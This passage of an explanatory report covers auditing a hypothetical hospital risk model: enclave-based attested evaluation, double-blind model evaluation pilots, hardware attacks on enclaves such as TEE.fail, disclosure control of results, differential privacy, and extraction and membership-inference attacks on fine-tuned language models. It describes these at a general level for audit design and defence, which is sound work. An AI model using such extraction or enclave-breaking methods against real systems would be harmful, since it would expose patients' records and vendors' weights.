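The procedure is harder to apply if the vendor also wants to hide the code that runs its model. The registry would then see a fingerprint of code it had never read, and that code might send records out. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions on an approved list that cannot use the network, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, suggests using publicly known tools to inspect the secret code inside an enclave and releasing only the verdict. Imamura's prototype ran a syntax check and a security scanner on Python scripts, a much simpler task than inspecting the software behind a large model.

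### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete audit built around enclaves. The model provider, the auditor, a regulator and the model's eventual users all rely on a cloud company, but they don't need to trust it. The auditor shows its test code and data to the regulator but not to the provider.

In an optional first step, the provider loads its model into an enclave that makes a compressed copy and certifies which original it came from. For the audit, the provider and the auditor each check a new enclave and send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases a single overall result. It also issues a signed statement, recorded in a public log, that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Later, when somebody uses the model, another enclave runs it only if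 the model's fingerprint matches the log, and each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

In the invented audit, this last step would let a doctor's computer check that today's scores come from the version the evaluator tested, so the vendor could not submit one model and sell another.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter so that it would fit. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), articles to summarize (XSum) and user messages that might provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). They repeated the tests without an enclave, and again on a GPU with the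 model at its usual 16-bit precision.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

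With the same number of cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining extra cost comes from not using a GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the four-core machine without an enclave.

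At these rates, reading 2,000 tokens about each of 10,000 patients would take 126 days and cost about $1,160 in the enclave, compared with about 28 hours and about $24 on the GPU.

The compression is a more serious problem for an audit than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed copy's result as a valid approximation of the full model's, but in their own test the copy got noticeably fewer questions right. It might also make different mistakes about small groups of patients, so an evaluator should test the version that doctors use.

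Enclaves that include a GPU have since removed most of these obstacles. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead at under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, measured 1 to 3% on newer Nvidia chips, with a model of 229 billion parameters spread over four or eight GPUs. The overhead rose to between 30 and 40% when the software was badly set up, or when the model read long inputs and wrote short answers. Testing a risk score fits the second case, because the model reads a patient's history and returns one number. Even with 40% overhead, a 28-hour test would finish within two days.

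### What the OpenMined pilots kept secret

Schnabl and colleagues used a public model and public benchmarks, so their prototype couldn't show whether two wary organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets. OpenMined, which develops PySyft, has taken part in two pilots with outside organisations.

The first, in 2024, involved staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Nothing in the enclave was secret, and the researcher running the test could see the model's architecture. The whole process took 28 minutes with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest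 of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had previously relied on contracts and a promise not to log outside evaluators' prompts. In the pilot, AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used reserve test prompts that MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

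The weights had better protection than the prompts. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get an identical file. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot probably made an accidental leak of the prompts much less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat.

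Neither pilot used records about real people. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect data owners as well as AI developers.

### Alternatives to an enclave

A neutral host can do the same job on ordinary computers. The vendor gives its model and the registry gives its data to an organisation with no stake in the result, much as hospitals and software vendors did on Sweden's VAI-B platform. The host's staff can read both, so this arrangement depends on their honesty and security, but the vendor doesn't have to adapt its software to an enclave.

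If a model's weights are already public, the registry can download it and run it inside its own environment. It needs an enclave only if it rents the machine from a company it doesn't fully trust. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes such a setup, in which public models run in an enclave on one GPU and a separate model monitors them. But many vendors train a public model further on their own data and sell the resulting new model, which they keep secret. Testing the public original gives only weak evidence about the new model.

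Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust special hardware. The vendor would publish a fingerprint of its weights, calculate the scores, and attach a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint had produced them. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. This would prevent the vendor from swapping models, but it wouldn't keep patients' records private from the vendor, because whoever calculates the scores and the proof normally needs both the model and the records.

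The proofs also require too much computation for large models. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, calls the computation prohibitive at tens of billions of parameters, although researchers have produced proofs for selected neural networks. Imamura explains that the computation required for a proof grows with the complexity of the calculation, whereas an enclave runs existing software with a roughly constant overhead. A proof for a small conventional risk score might be practical. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating on records without decrypting them, would hide the records from the vendor, but Bicakci says it is several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

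### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases on fully updated machines. They could then also defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had become public a few weeks earlier.

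An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge the report in step 4. The registry would then send records to an ordinary computer, believing it was an enclave. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the machine, but SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

It therefore matters who owns the data centre. A vendor that hosts the enclave in its own data centre has the opportunity and a motive to attack it, and so does a registry that hosts the enclave and wants to see the model. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, and considers large cloud companies natural candidates because outsiders can rarely get near their machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes proposals for the attestation to include evidence that the program is running on a specific, registered machine in a secured data centre. That would make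 it harder to use a key stolen from another machine.

Some attacks don't require access to the building. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted data. It also lists a flaw Google found in February 2025 that let malicious low-level code run on AMD chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update. The attestation report includes the version of the chip's internal software, so the registry should reject reports that list a version with known flaws.

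Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the keys and keeps its lowest-level software secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one victim. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' chips. This would make the result harder to fake, but a failure in any one chip would expose the model and the test data.

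### What attestation does not prove

An enclave protects the records while the program runs, but it will release whatever the program is written to release. If the agreed program produces a table showing that the only 93-year-old in a district went into hospital, the enclave will release that table. Tlaie and Farrell warn that people can sometimes work out the underlying data from summary results. The registry still has to check the results and should receive them first.

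Attestation also can't show that a test was any good. As Bicakci points out, it can certify that the right model processed the right input, but not that the model made a good decision. If a hospital records missing blood pressures as 999, the enclave will produce a wrong answer with a valid attestation. Attestation can't establish that the registry supplied genuine records either, only that the program used a file with a certain fingerprint.

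A vendor could also run twenty attested audits and publish only the best one. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on an audit specify the required test beforehand. In the invented case, the health authority should name the cutoff, the groups and the period before the first run, and the contract should require a public record of every run.

### How to test the invented model

Suppose the vendor agrees to give its weights to a neutral host, such as a cloud company or university computing centre that is independent of both the vendor and the health authority. The registry sends the host the model's inputs under new codes but withholds the hospital admissions the model is meant to predict, so the vendor's program can't look up the answers. The host returns the scores to the registry, which attaches them to the evaluator's reduced file. If the host has suitable machines, it should run the model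 in an enclave, which protects both the model and the data from the host's own staff at little extra cost. The agreed program can include the fingerprint of the weights in the attestation report, and the registry can compare it with the fingerprint of the version doctors use.

If the vendor offers only hosted access, the registry should not send it the records for the audit, and may not need to. Doctors already use the model, so the health authority should have last year's scores, and the vendor has already processed the records behind them. The registry can match those scores with the admissions that followed without giving the vendor anything new. The vendor also can't substitute a better model for the audit, because doctors have already acted on these scores.

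The drawback is that doctors called in the patients with the highest scores. If this kept some of them out of hospital, the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. The false omission rate is more reliable here, because it concerns people below the cutoff, whom doctors did not call in. Evaluators also can't tell from stored scores how a new version would perform.

Before the authority buys the model, there are no stored scores. The registry could ask 1,000 patients for permission to send their records to the vendor, but only about 50 would have an emergency admission in a year, and perhaps one of those would belong to the ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population. The evaluator could send invented patient records to see whether changing only the district changes the score, but this would not show how accurate the score is. The authority should therefore make testing by a neutral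 host or in an enclave a condition of purchase, since it has the most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract.

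## Checking results before they leave

The evaluator's results in the invented audit are still on the registry's machines. Before they leave, somebody has to make sure that no reader could learn anything about a particular patient from them. Statisticians call this statistical disclosure control, and it covers the "safe outputs" item of the Five Safes. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), from a British project on partly automated checking, ranks outputs as the least risky of the five for the people in the data. That is probably true of most research papers, but an audit is riskier because it deliberately divides people into small groups and reports what happened to each.

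### How a summary can reveal a person

The simplest danger is a table cell that counts very few people. Suppose a table shows that the model missed one person over 85 from a particular ethnic group in a particular district. Neighbours may know who that is, and can then work out that the person had an emergency admission.

As with k-anonymity, a bigger group doesn't help if everyone in it had the same outcome. If 14 people over 85 from that ethnic group live in the district and all 14 went into hospital, anyone who knows one of them learns that this person was admitted. A zero can be just as revealing, since it means nobody in the group had the outcome. But some zeros follow from a definition and reveal nothing. For example, nobody above the cutoff can be a missed case, because a missed case is someone the model placed below it. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of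 Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) calls these structural zeros and notes that checkers usually allow them.

Differencing, the subtraction trick that can get around DataSHIELD's minimum counts, also works on published tables. Suppose the evaluator publishes these figures for people over 85 in one district whom the model placed below the cutoff:

| | Patients | Missed cases |
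|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 412 | 37 |
| Everyone except one ethnic group | 411 | 36 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Only one of these patients belongs to the ethnic group, and that person had an emergency admission. The two tables may come from different teams or years, so a checker who looks only at the evaluator's files could miss the problem.

### What an audit needs to release

For each group, the evaluator wants to publish a confusion matrix, which counts how many people the model flagged and didn't flag, and how many of each were admitted. The ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population has about 800 adults and 40 admissions in each district. If the model flagged 32 of those 40, it missed 8 and its sensitivity is 80%. A checker who considers 8 too small to publish has to hide a second number as well, because readers could otherwise subtract 32 from 40. The checker also has to make sure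 that nobody can work out either hidden number from the regional totals.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how sensitivity and false alarms both rise as the cutoff falls. An exact curve takes one step up for each person admitted and one step to the right for each person not admitted. Analysis software often saves the score at which each step occurs, so a vendor or doctor with a list of names and scores could work out who was admitted. The evaluator can avoid this by releasing only the area under the curve, or the results at a few cutoffs chosen beforehand.

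Calibration curves are risky at the low end. If the evaluator sorts the 800 adults by predicted risk into ten groups of 80, most of the 40 admissions should fall in the top few groups, and some of the lower groups may have one or none. Three or four wider groups would help. The evaluator could also release the intercept and slope of a logistic regression, because Preen and colleagues class regression coefficients as safe if there are enough records. Their default test requires at least ten more records than estimated coefficients, and here there are 798 more.

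That test has a gap. An evaluator could add a yes-or-no column that is "yes" for only one person. In a linear regression, the fitted value for that person would be their actual outcome, and the regression would still pass the test. Preen and colleagues list minimum group sizes for regressions as future work.

The vendor's engineers would probably learn most from individual errors, such as the full history of a patient the model missed. But that history is a patient record, and no threshold makes it safe to release. The evaluator can instead describe a pattern shared by at least ten missed patients, or invent a patient who triggers the same error. It should build the invented patient from a description of the fault, because a real record with a few details changed still contains real patient data.

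A language model's example prompts and responses can also reveal sensitive data. A prompt made from a doctor's notes contains details about the patient, and the response may repeat them. Minimum counts don't protect text, so a person has to read all of it. It is safer to publish the number of failures of each type and illustrate them with prompts written from scratch.

Logs and code need checking too, because error messages are not the only part of them that can reveal personal data. A script may contain a line that excludes patient 48213 by number. A notebook, which stores code together with its results, may still contain a printout of somebody's records. The *SDE disclosure control and output checking policy* of NENC SDE, an NHS environment in the north of England, therefore covers everything users take off the platform, not only results. The guide *Operations in Output checking* recommends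 that two people check results, one after the other, and that one person check code.

### Thresholds and rounding

Most checks begin with a minimum count, but data holders set very different ones. SACRO's software defaults to ten people per cell, though each data holder can change this, and DataSHIELD defaults to three. UK Biobank advises researchers to suppress very small numbers and round the others to a multiple of at least five. For websites where visitors can browse summary statistics, it recommends at least 100 participants in each cell.

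The same result from the invented audit would therefore look quite different depending on whose rules applied:

| Rule | Flagged (32) | Missed (8) | Sensitivity that readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSHIELD default, at least 3 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| UK Biobank guidance, rounding to 5 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| SACRO default, at least 10 | 32 | Fails | None, unless a checker allows an exception |
| UK Biobank guidance for web browsers, at least 100 | Withheld | Withheld | None |

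Rounding counts to the nearest five would have prevented the subtraction in the earlier example, since 412 and 411 both become 410, and 37 and 36 both become 35. But a reader can work out the original counts if the evaluator also prints the exact rate. Of all the pairs of counts that round to 35 and 410, only 37 out of 412 gives 8.98%. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to use the rounded values in the totals they report. The evaluator should calculate rates from them too, which here gives 8.5%.

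Amounts of money need another test, because one or two large values can make up most of a total. By default, SACRO's software fails a figure if the two largest contributors account for 90% or more of it. Output checkers told SACRO that they rarely see this problem except in business data. It would matter more in an audit of a tax authority's model than in one of hospital admissions.

### When the rules remove the group under test

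A fairness audit has trouble with small groups even before anyone applies a threshold. With 40 admissions and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 0.12,$$

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. For a district's whole population, with about 2,000 admissions, the margin is less than 2 points. The small group needs every record it has, and it is also the first that a minimum count will remove.

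The threshold also makes good results harder to publish. A group needs 50 admissions before a model with 80% sensitivity would be expected to miss ten people, and 200 admissions if the model has 95% sensitivity.

Suppression can even make the published figures misleading. Suppose the model's true sensitivity for the small ethnic group is 80% in all 25 districts, and each district has 40 admissions. The number of missed cases will vary by chance from district to district. If the registry withholds the figures for every district with fewer than ten missed cases, it will release figures for about seven of the 25. Their average sensitivity will be about 72%, because the registry has removed the districts where the model did best.

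The registry can prevent this by deciding which groups to publish before anyone sees the results. It could also apply the threshold to the 40 admissions and let a checker judge whether the 8 missed cases are safe to release. Eight people among 800 are hard to identify from a count alone, as long as no other table divides the same people further. The report should name any groups the registry still withholds, so that readers don't assume the model had no problem with them.

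### Ways to keep small groups in the report

The evaluator can combine data until the group is large enough. If sensitivity stays at 80%, the margins would be:

| Data used for the ethnic group | Admissions | Margin, in points | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One district, one year | 40 | 12.4 | Some cells fall below ten |
| A similar district from another registry added | 80 | 8.8 | Both must use the same model version and definitions |
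| One district, three years | 120 | 7.2 | The vendor may have changed the model |
| Five neighbouring districts, one year | 200 | 5.5 | Hides one badly served district |
| Whole region, one year | 1,000 | 2.5 | Allows no comparison of districts |

The margin for three years is somewhat optimistic, because some people will have admissions in more than one year and the model may miss the same person each time.

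Merging ethnic groups is more dangerous than merging places or years because it can hide differences in how well the model works for each group. If the model finds 90% of admissions in one group and 70% in another of the same size, the merged figure is 80%. In the invented audit, the evaluator should publish regional figures for each ethnic group and district figures for the whole population. It can examine combinations of ethnic group and district inside the environment and ask to release one only if it finds something wrong. The checker must then check for differencing again, because anyone who has the regional total and the figures for 24 of the 25 districts can calculate the figure for the last one.

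If the evaluator finds a serious problem in a group that is still too small to publish, it could put the exact figures in a confidential annex for the regulator. The registry may want the regulator's staff to read the annex inside the environment, so they would need to be approved as users. The public report should say that the annex exists and which groups it covers. The annex should be a last resort, because the public can't check the figures and has to trust the regulator to act on them.

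### Adding noise with differential privacy

Thresholds and rounding depend on guesses about what else a reader knows. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever other tables that reader has or later obtains. The guarantee applies to the procedure that produces a result, and that procedure must include some randomness.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the registry that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

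$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, any result is at most 1.65 times as likely with a given person's record as without it. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour is among the missed cases could be at most 62% sure after seeing a count of those cases published at this setting.

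The usual way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the registry adds a random number $z$ from the distribution

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the true count changes by 1, the probability of publishing any given value changes by a factor of at most $e^{1/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is about 2.8, which is 7% of a count of 40 but 0.07% of a count of 4,000.

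This noise would largely prevent the disclosure in the differencing example. If the registry added separate noise to the 37 and the 36, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 4, so a reader could learn little from it.

But results for small groups again lose the most accuracy. About 95% of the time, the published number of missed cases would be within 6 of the true number, so 8 could easily appear as 2 or 14. Even if the evaluator knew that there were exactly 40 admissions, the measured sensitivity could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. That range is wider than the one from chance alone, and the two errors combine.

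A privacy budget, like the one PySyft enforced, is a limit on the total $\varepsilon$. If one answer uses $\varepsilon_1$ and the next uses $\varepsilon_2$, together they use at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. The registry has to count repeated questions too, because an evaluator who asked for the same count 100 times, with new noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.28, which is usually enough to find the exact number. The registry can avoid wasting budget on repeats by storing its first answer and giving it again.

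Publishing a table of missed cases in all 25 districts causes no more privacy loss than publishing a single count, because each person lives in only one district and can change only one of the numbers. Tables by age, ethnicity and sex describe the same people again, so each adds to the loss. If the registry allows a privacy loss of 0.5 for each of the four tables, the total is 2, and the suspicious neighbour could be up to 88% sure. To keep the total at 0.5, the registry would have to limit the loss to 0.125 per table. The standard deviation would then rise to 11.3, or 28% of a count of 40.

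Differential privacy therefore suits the large tables in the invented audit much better than the small ones. The registry could use it for district totals and have people check the regional figures for each ethnic group. Preen and colleagues plan to add it to SACRO's software as an option, and UK Biobank's oversight committee has recommended research into it. The mathematics does not determine the right $\varepsilon$, so the registry has to choose a value and should publish it.

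### Who does the checking

The vast majority of the UK's secure environments relied on manual checking in a survey cited by Jefferson and Smith. Two members of staff typically look at each result. This should take minutes, according to SACRO, but there are so many requests that researchers in some facilities wait ten days. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that OpenSAFELY answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven, and that the turnaround at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) is five days. OpenSAFELY's figures measure the time to a reply, which may be a request for changes, so an evaluator should allow for several rounds.

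Checkers can treat a threshold as a rule or as a starting point. Under a rules-based system, a table cell with a count of nine fails if the minimum is ten, and nobody can make an exception. Under a principles-based system, the researcher can ask for an exception but has to show that the result doesn't disclose anything sensitive, that it is important, and that the case is exceptional. The checker makes the final decision.

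Preen and colleagues favour the principles-based approach because a fixed rule is almost always too strict for some results and too loose for others. A ban on zeros would block harmless structural zeros, while a minimum of ten would let through both tables in the differencing example. Alves and Ritchie (2020), in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, add that the principles-based approach suits an agency's staffing better and encourages researchers to cooperate. Staff can approve most results quickly using simple rules of thumb and spend their time on the difficult ones.

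Those arguments are convincing for ordinary research, but an audit complicates them. Checkers told SACRO that they deal with exceptions most weeks or every few weeks, usually over small numbers or differencing. An audit by ethnic group and district could produce dozens at once. Each time, registry staff would have to decide whether an unflattering figure was important enough to release, and their employer may be the authority that bought the model. The evaluator and the registry should therefore agree on the table layouts, including the groups and thresholds, before the model runs. That settles importance in advance, so the checkers have to judge only the risk to patients.

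### What the SACRO software can do

SACRO's software runs the routine checks while the researcher is still working. It supports Python, R and Stata, three common languages for data analysis. In Python, the researcher types "acro" in front of a familiar command, such as the one that makes a table. The software produces the table and lists the cells that fail each test. The researcher can then have the software blank out those cells, redesign the table, or request an exception.

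The human checker sees the results in a separate viewer, with the problem cells in red, and approves or rejects each file. A pass means only that the file has met the minimum tests. The software accepts any text as the reason for an exception (Preen and colleagues use "Trust me, I'm a professor!" in their demonstration), so a person still has to read the reasons.

The software handles confusion matrices and most regressions well. It can't test an ROC curve, so the evaluator would have to submit the curve as an unsupported file for manual checking. The biggest gap for an audit is that the software doesn't compare outputs with each other, so it would pass both tables in the differencing example. Its developers are looking for ways to flag such risks across a researcher's session and to build a library of earlier outputs for comparison.

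The trials so far are encouraging but give little idea of how often the software is wrong. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes an account from the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland, where staff ran the software on files from past projects and compared the results with earlier human checks. They concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker, but the account doesn't include the number of files or errors. Staff also had trouble installing the software and wanted it to cover more types of analysis in R.

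Later users had similar problems. In *Testing SACRO in the wild*, Green describes researchers whose statistical software was too old. Green also describes a Stata command that SACRO could not interpret because it prepared the data and fitted a regression in one step, so the researchers had to split it into two commands.

The East of England's secure data environment has since started using the software for routine descriptive statistics. DARE UK (2026), a programme that funds work on secure environments, presented the results in July. The team found that checking became more consistent and easier to audit, but complex results still needed manual review, and the software did not fully support some methods and charts. The ONS has also explored semi-automated checking. The UK Data Service is leading another trial, SOCRATES, which was due to run until October 2026.

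### Error rates and staff costs

SACRO's consensus statement urges secure environments to monitor the error rates of people and software, for example by recording how often the first checker stops a result. Neither the Grampian account nor DARE UK's presentation gives such a rate. The number of known leaks would be a poor substitute, because a checker who misses a disclosive table usually doesn't find out.

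A registry could measure how often its checkers miss faults by mixing faulty tables into their normal work without telling them. It would need many such tables. If the checkers caught all of 20 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If they caught all of 300, the upper limit would be about 1%.

The test should cover the pair of checkers as well as each person. If each misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But the second checker may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved the file. Both may also overlook that subtracting one table from another could reveal confidential information (differencing), because neither has seen the other table.

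Manual checking becomes expensive in a large service. The ONS service supports more than 800 projects, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*. UK Biobank, which is only now introducing output checks, estimated that doing them by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At £50,000 a year each, they would cost over £4 million a year. UK Biobank decided to buy an automated system instead, arguing that it would also be more consistent. According to its June 2026 schedule, the airlock would be ready in October or November, and the AI-based software that decides which files are safe would follow between April and June 2027.

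A single audit needs far less staff time. If the evaluator submits 200 tables and two checkers spend five minutes each on every table, the registry needs about 33 hours. The evaluator can reduce this by submitting only the tables it intends to publish, in a few standard formats, as *Operations in Output checking* recommends. Submitting fewer tables also gives outsiders fewer pairs to subtract from each other.

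## Deciding whether a model that has learned from the data may leave

So far the evaluator has taken only results out of the registry. But if the audit finds that the vendor's model underestimates risk in some districts, the vendor will probably want to correct the model using the registry's records and take the corrected version away. A large model is a file of numbers that nobody can check by reading, and some of them may encode parts of the records it learned from.

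### When an audit starts to train a model

Running a fixed model on a million records doesn't change its weights. The registry can confirm this by comparing the weight file's fingerprint before and after the run. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new records, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts those records better, so the new weights contain information about the patients.

Recalibration also learns from the records, but the privacy risk depends on the method. If the vendor fits one intercept and one slope to a million people, the correction is two numbers, and a checker can treat them like any other regression result. A more detailed method groups people by score and replaces each score with the share of that group who went into hospital. If the top group contains three people and all three went into hospital, the corrected model gives anyone with such a score a risk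 of 100%. Somebody who knows that one of the three was in the data then learns that this person was admitted.

An evaluator can also train something by accident, or save a file that contains patient data without realising it.

| Step in the audit | What the saved file may contain |
|---|---|
| Training a probe on the model's inner layers to find out why it misses patients | Weights fitted to individual outcomes |
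| Saving a language model's cache to speed up a second run | An encoded copy of the notes it has processed |
| Putting real cases into a prompt as examples | The cases themselves |
| Sorting errors with a nearest-neighbour model | Complete rows of patient data |
| Rescaling the inputs | Extreme values, such as the oldest patient's age |
| Building a vocabulary from doctors' notes | Rare words, including surnames |

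Nearest-neighbour models are the clearest case of models that contain their training data, because they make predictions by looking up the most similar stored records and can't work without them. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) describes one that predicted whether hospital patients would survive. Output checkers noticed the patient data inside and refused to release it. Support vector machines also keep some of the original rows.

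The safest rule for the invented audit is to keep inside any file that a program saves after reading the records, unless the file is one of the agreed results. The evaluator should keep a clean copy of its scripts outside so that it never needs to export the working folder.

### How a model can give away its training data

One way to exploit memorisation is an extraction attack, which recovers the contents of a record. For example, the attacker types the opening of a doctor's note, and the model completes it with the patient's real diagnosis.

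Membership inference reveals only whether a person's record was in the training data. It works because models are usually more confident about records they have trained on. Attribute inference uses the same tendency to fill in a missing fact. DARE UK gives the example of a member of parliament known to be a 62-year-old smoker with diabetes and asthma. An attacker could try every combination of weight and blood pressure to find the one that makes the model most confident.

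Patients with unusual records are the most exposed. A model can predict a typical patient well from thousands of similar ones, so storing that patient's details barely improves its predictions. If only one person in the region has a particular disease, the model can reduce its error on that person's record only by fitting it individually.

A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, even when the copies differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that an altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. Someone with a long illness may have dozens of notes in which doctors repeated the same paragraph with small changes. Removing exact duplicates would leave most of those notes in the training data.

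How much a membership attack reveals depends on how many of the candidates were in the data to begin with. Suppose that an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1% were in the training data. The attack catches 5% of members and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly identifies 50 of the 1,000 members and wrongly accuses 99 of the 99,000 others, so the chance that a positive result is right is

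$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 34\%.$$

If the false alarm rate were 1%, a positive result would be right less than 5% of the time. If half the people on the list were members, the original attack would be right 98% of the time.

Membership in the whole registry reveals little, because every adult in the region is in it. But if the vendor fine-tunes the model only on the 50,000 people who had an emergency admission, membership in the training data reveals that a person was admitted. These people make up 5% of the region's adults, so a positive result from the same attack would be right about 72% of the time.

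Real attacks vary widely in strength. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports tests of standard attacks on three fairly small language models, at a false alarm rate of 1%. On a healthcare dataset, the attacks identified between 0.3% and 4.6% of members. On MedInstruct, a set of medical instructions, the most successful attack identified 41%. If 1% of candidates were in the training data, a positive result would be correct at most about 4% of the time on the first dataset and 29% on the second. A registry therefore can't rely on a test that somebody else ran on different data.

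### Predicting an illness and remembering a patient

A model can predict someone's illness correctly without having memorised anything about that person. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. A good model should suggest tuberculosis from those symptoms, but it should not do so for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record included the disease.

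A model's prediction about a person reflects what it learned about the population if it would have made the same prediction without that person's record in the training data. Researchers usually can't retrain a model without each patient in turn, so they compare its predictions for patients in the training data with its predictions for similar patients who weren't in it. If the predictions are equally accurate for both groups, the model has probably learned about the population.

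An early study of doctors' notes shows why such a comparison is necessary. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on 1.2 million notes about 27,906 patients. The notes came with names removed, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then gave the model a patient's name with a blank for the illness, and ranked possible illnesses by how well each fitted the blank.

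The standard-sized model scored 0.61 for diagnosis codes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score doesn't by itself show a leak, because a ranking of illnesses by frequency scored 0.93. Even a model trained only on sentences linking names to illnesses did worse than that ranking. The models were also close to chance at revealing whether a name had been in the notes.

These results are weak reassurance about current models, because just 10% of the notes mentioned the patient's name and BERT isn't designed to write long passages. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models that generate text might memorise more. They still advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data.

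### Language models trained on hospital notes

Later work supports that warning. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. The training raised the accuracy of its first-choice diagnoses for other patients from 48.6% to 54.8%. But in 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 identifying details from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

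Some of these would be harmless or easy to guess. A model could guess an age correctly by chance, and the names may include doctors who signed reports. The researchers also measured how often the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from a record, which is much harder to do by chance. It did so 2.3% of the time after 50 tokens of input and 28% after 500. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 0% and 7%. The 7% probably reflects standard medical phrases, but most of the increase must come from fine-tuning.

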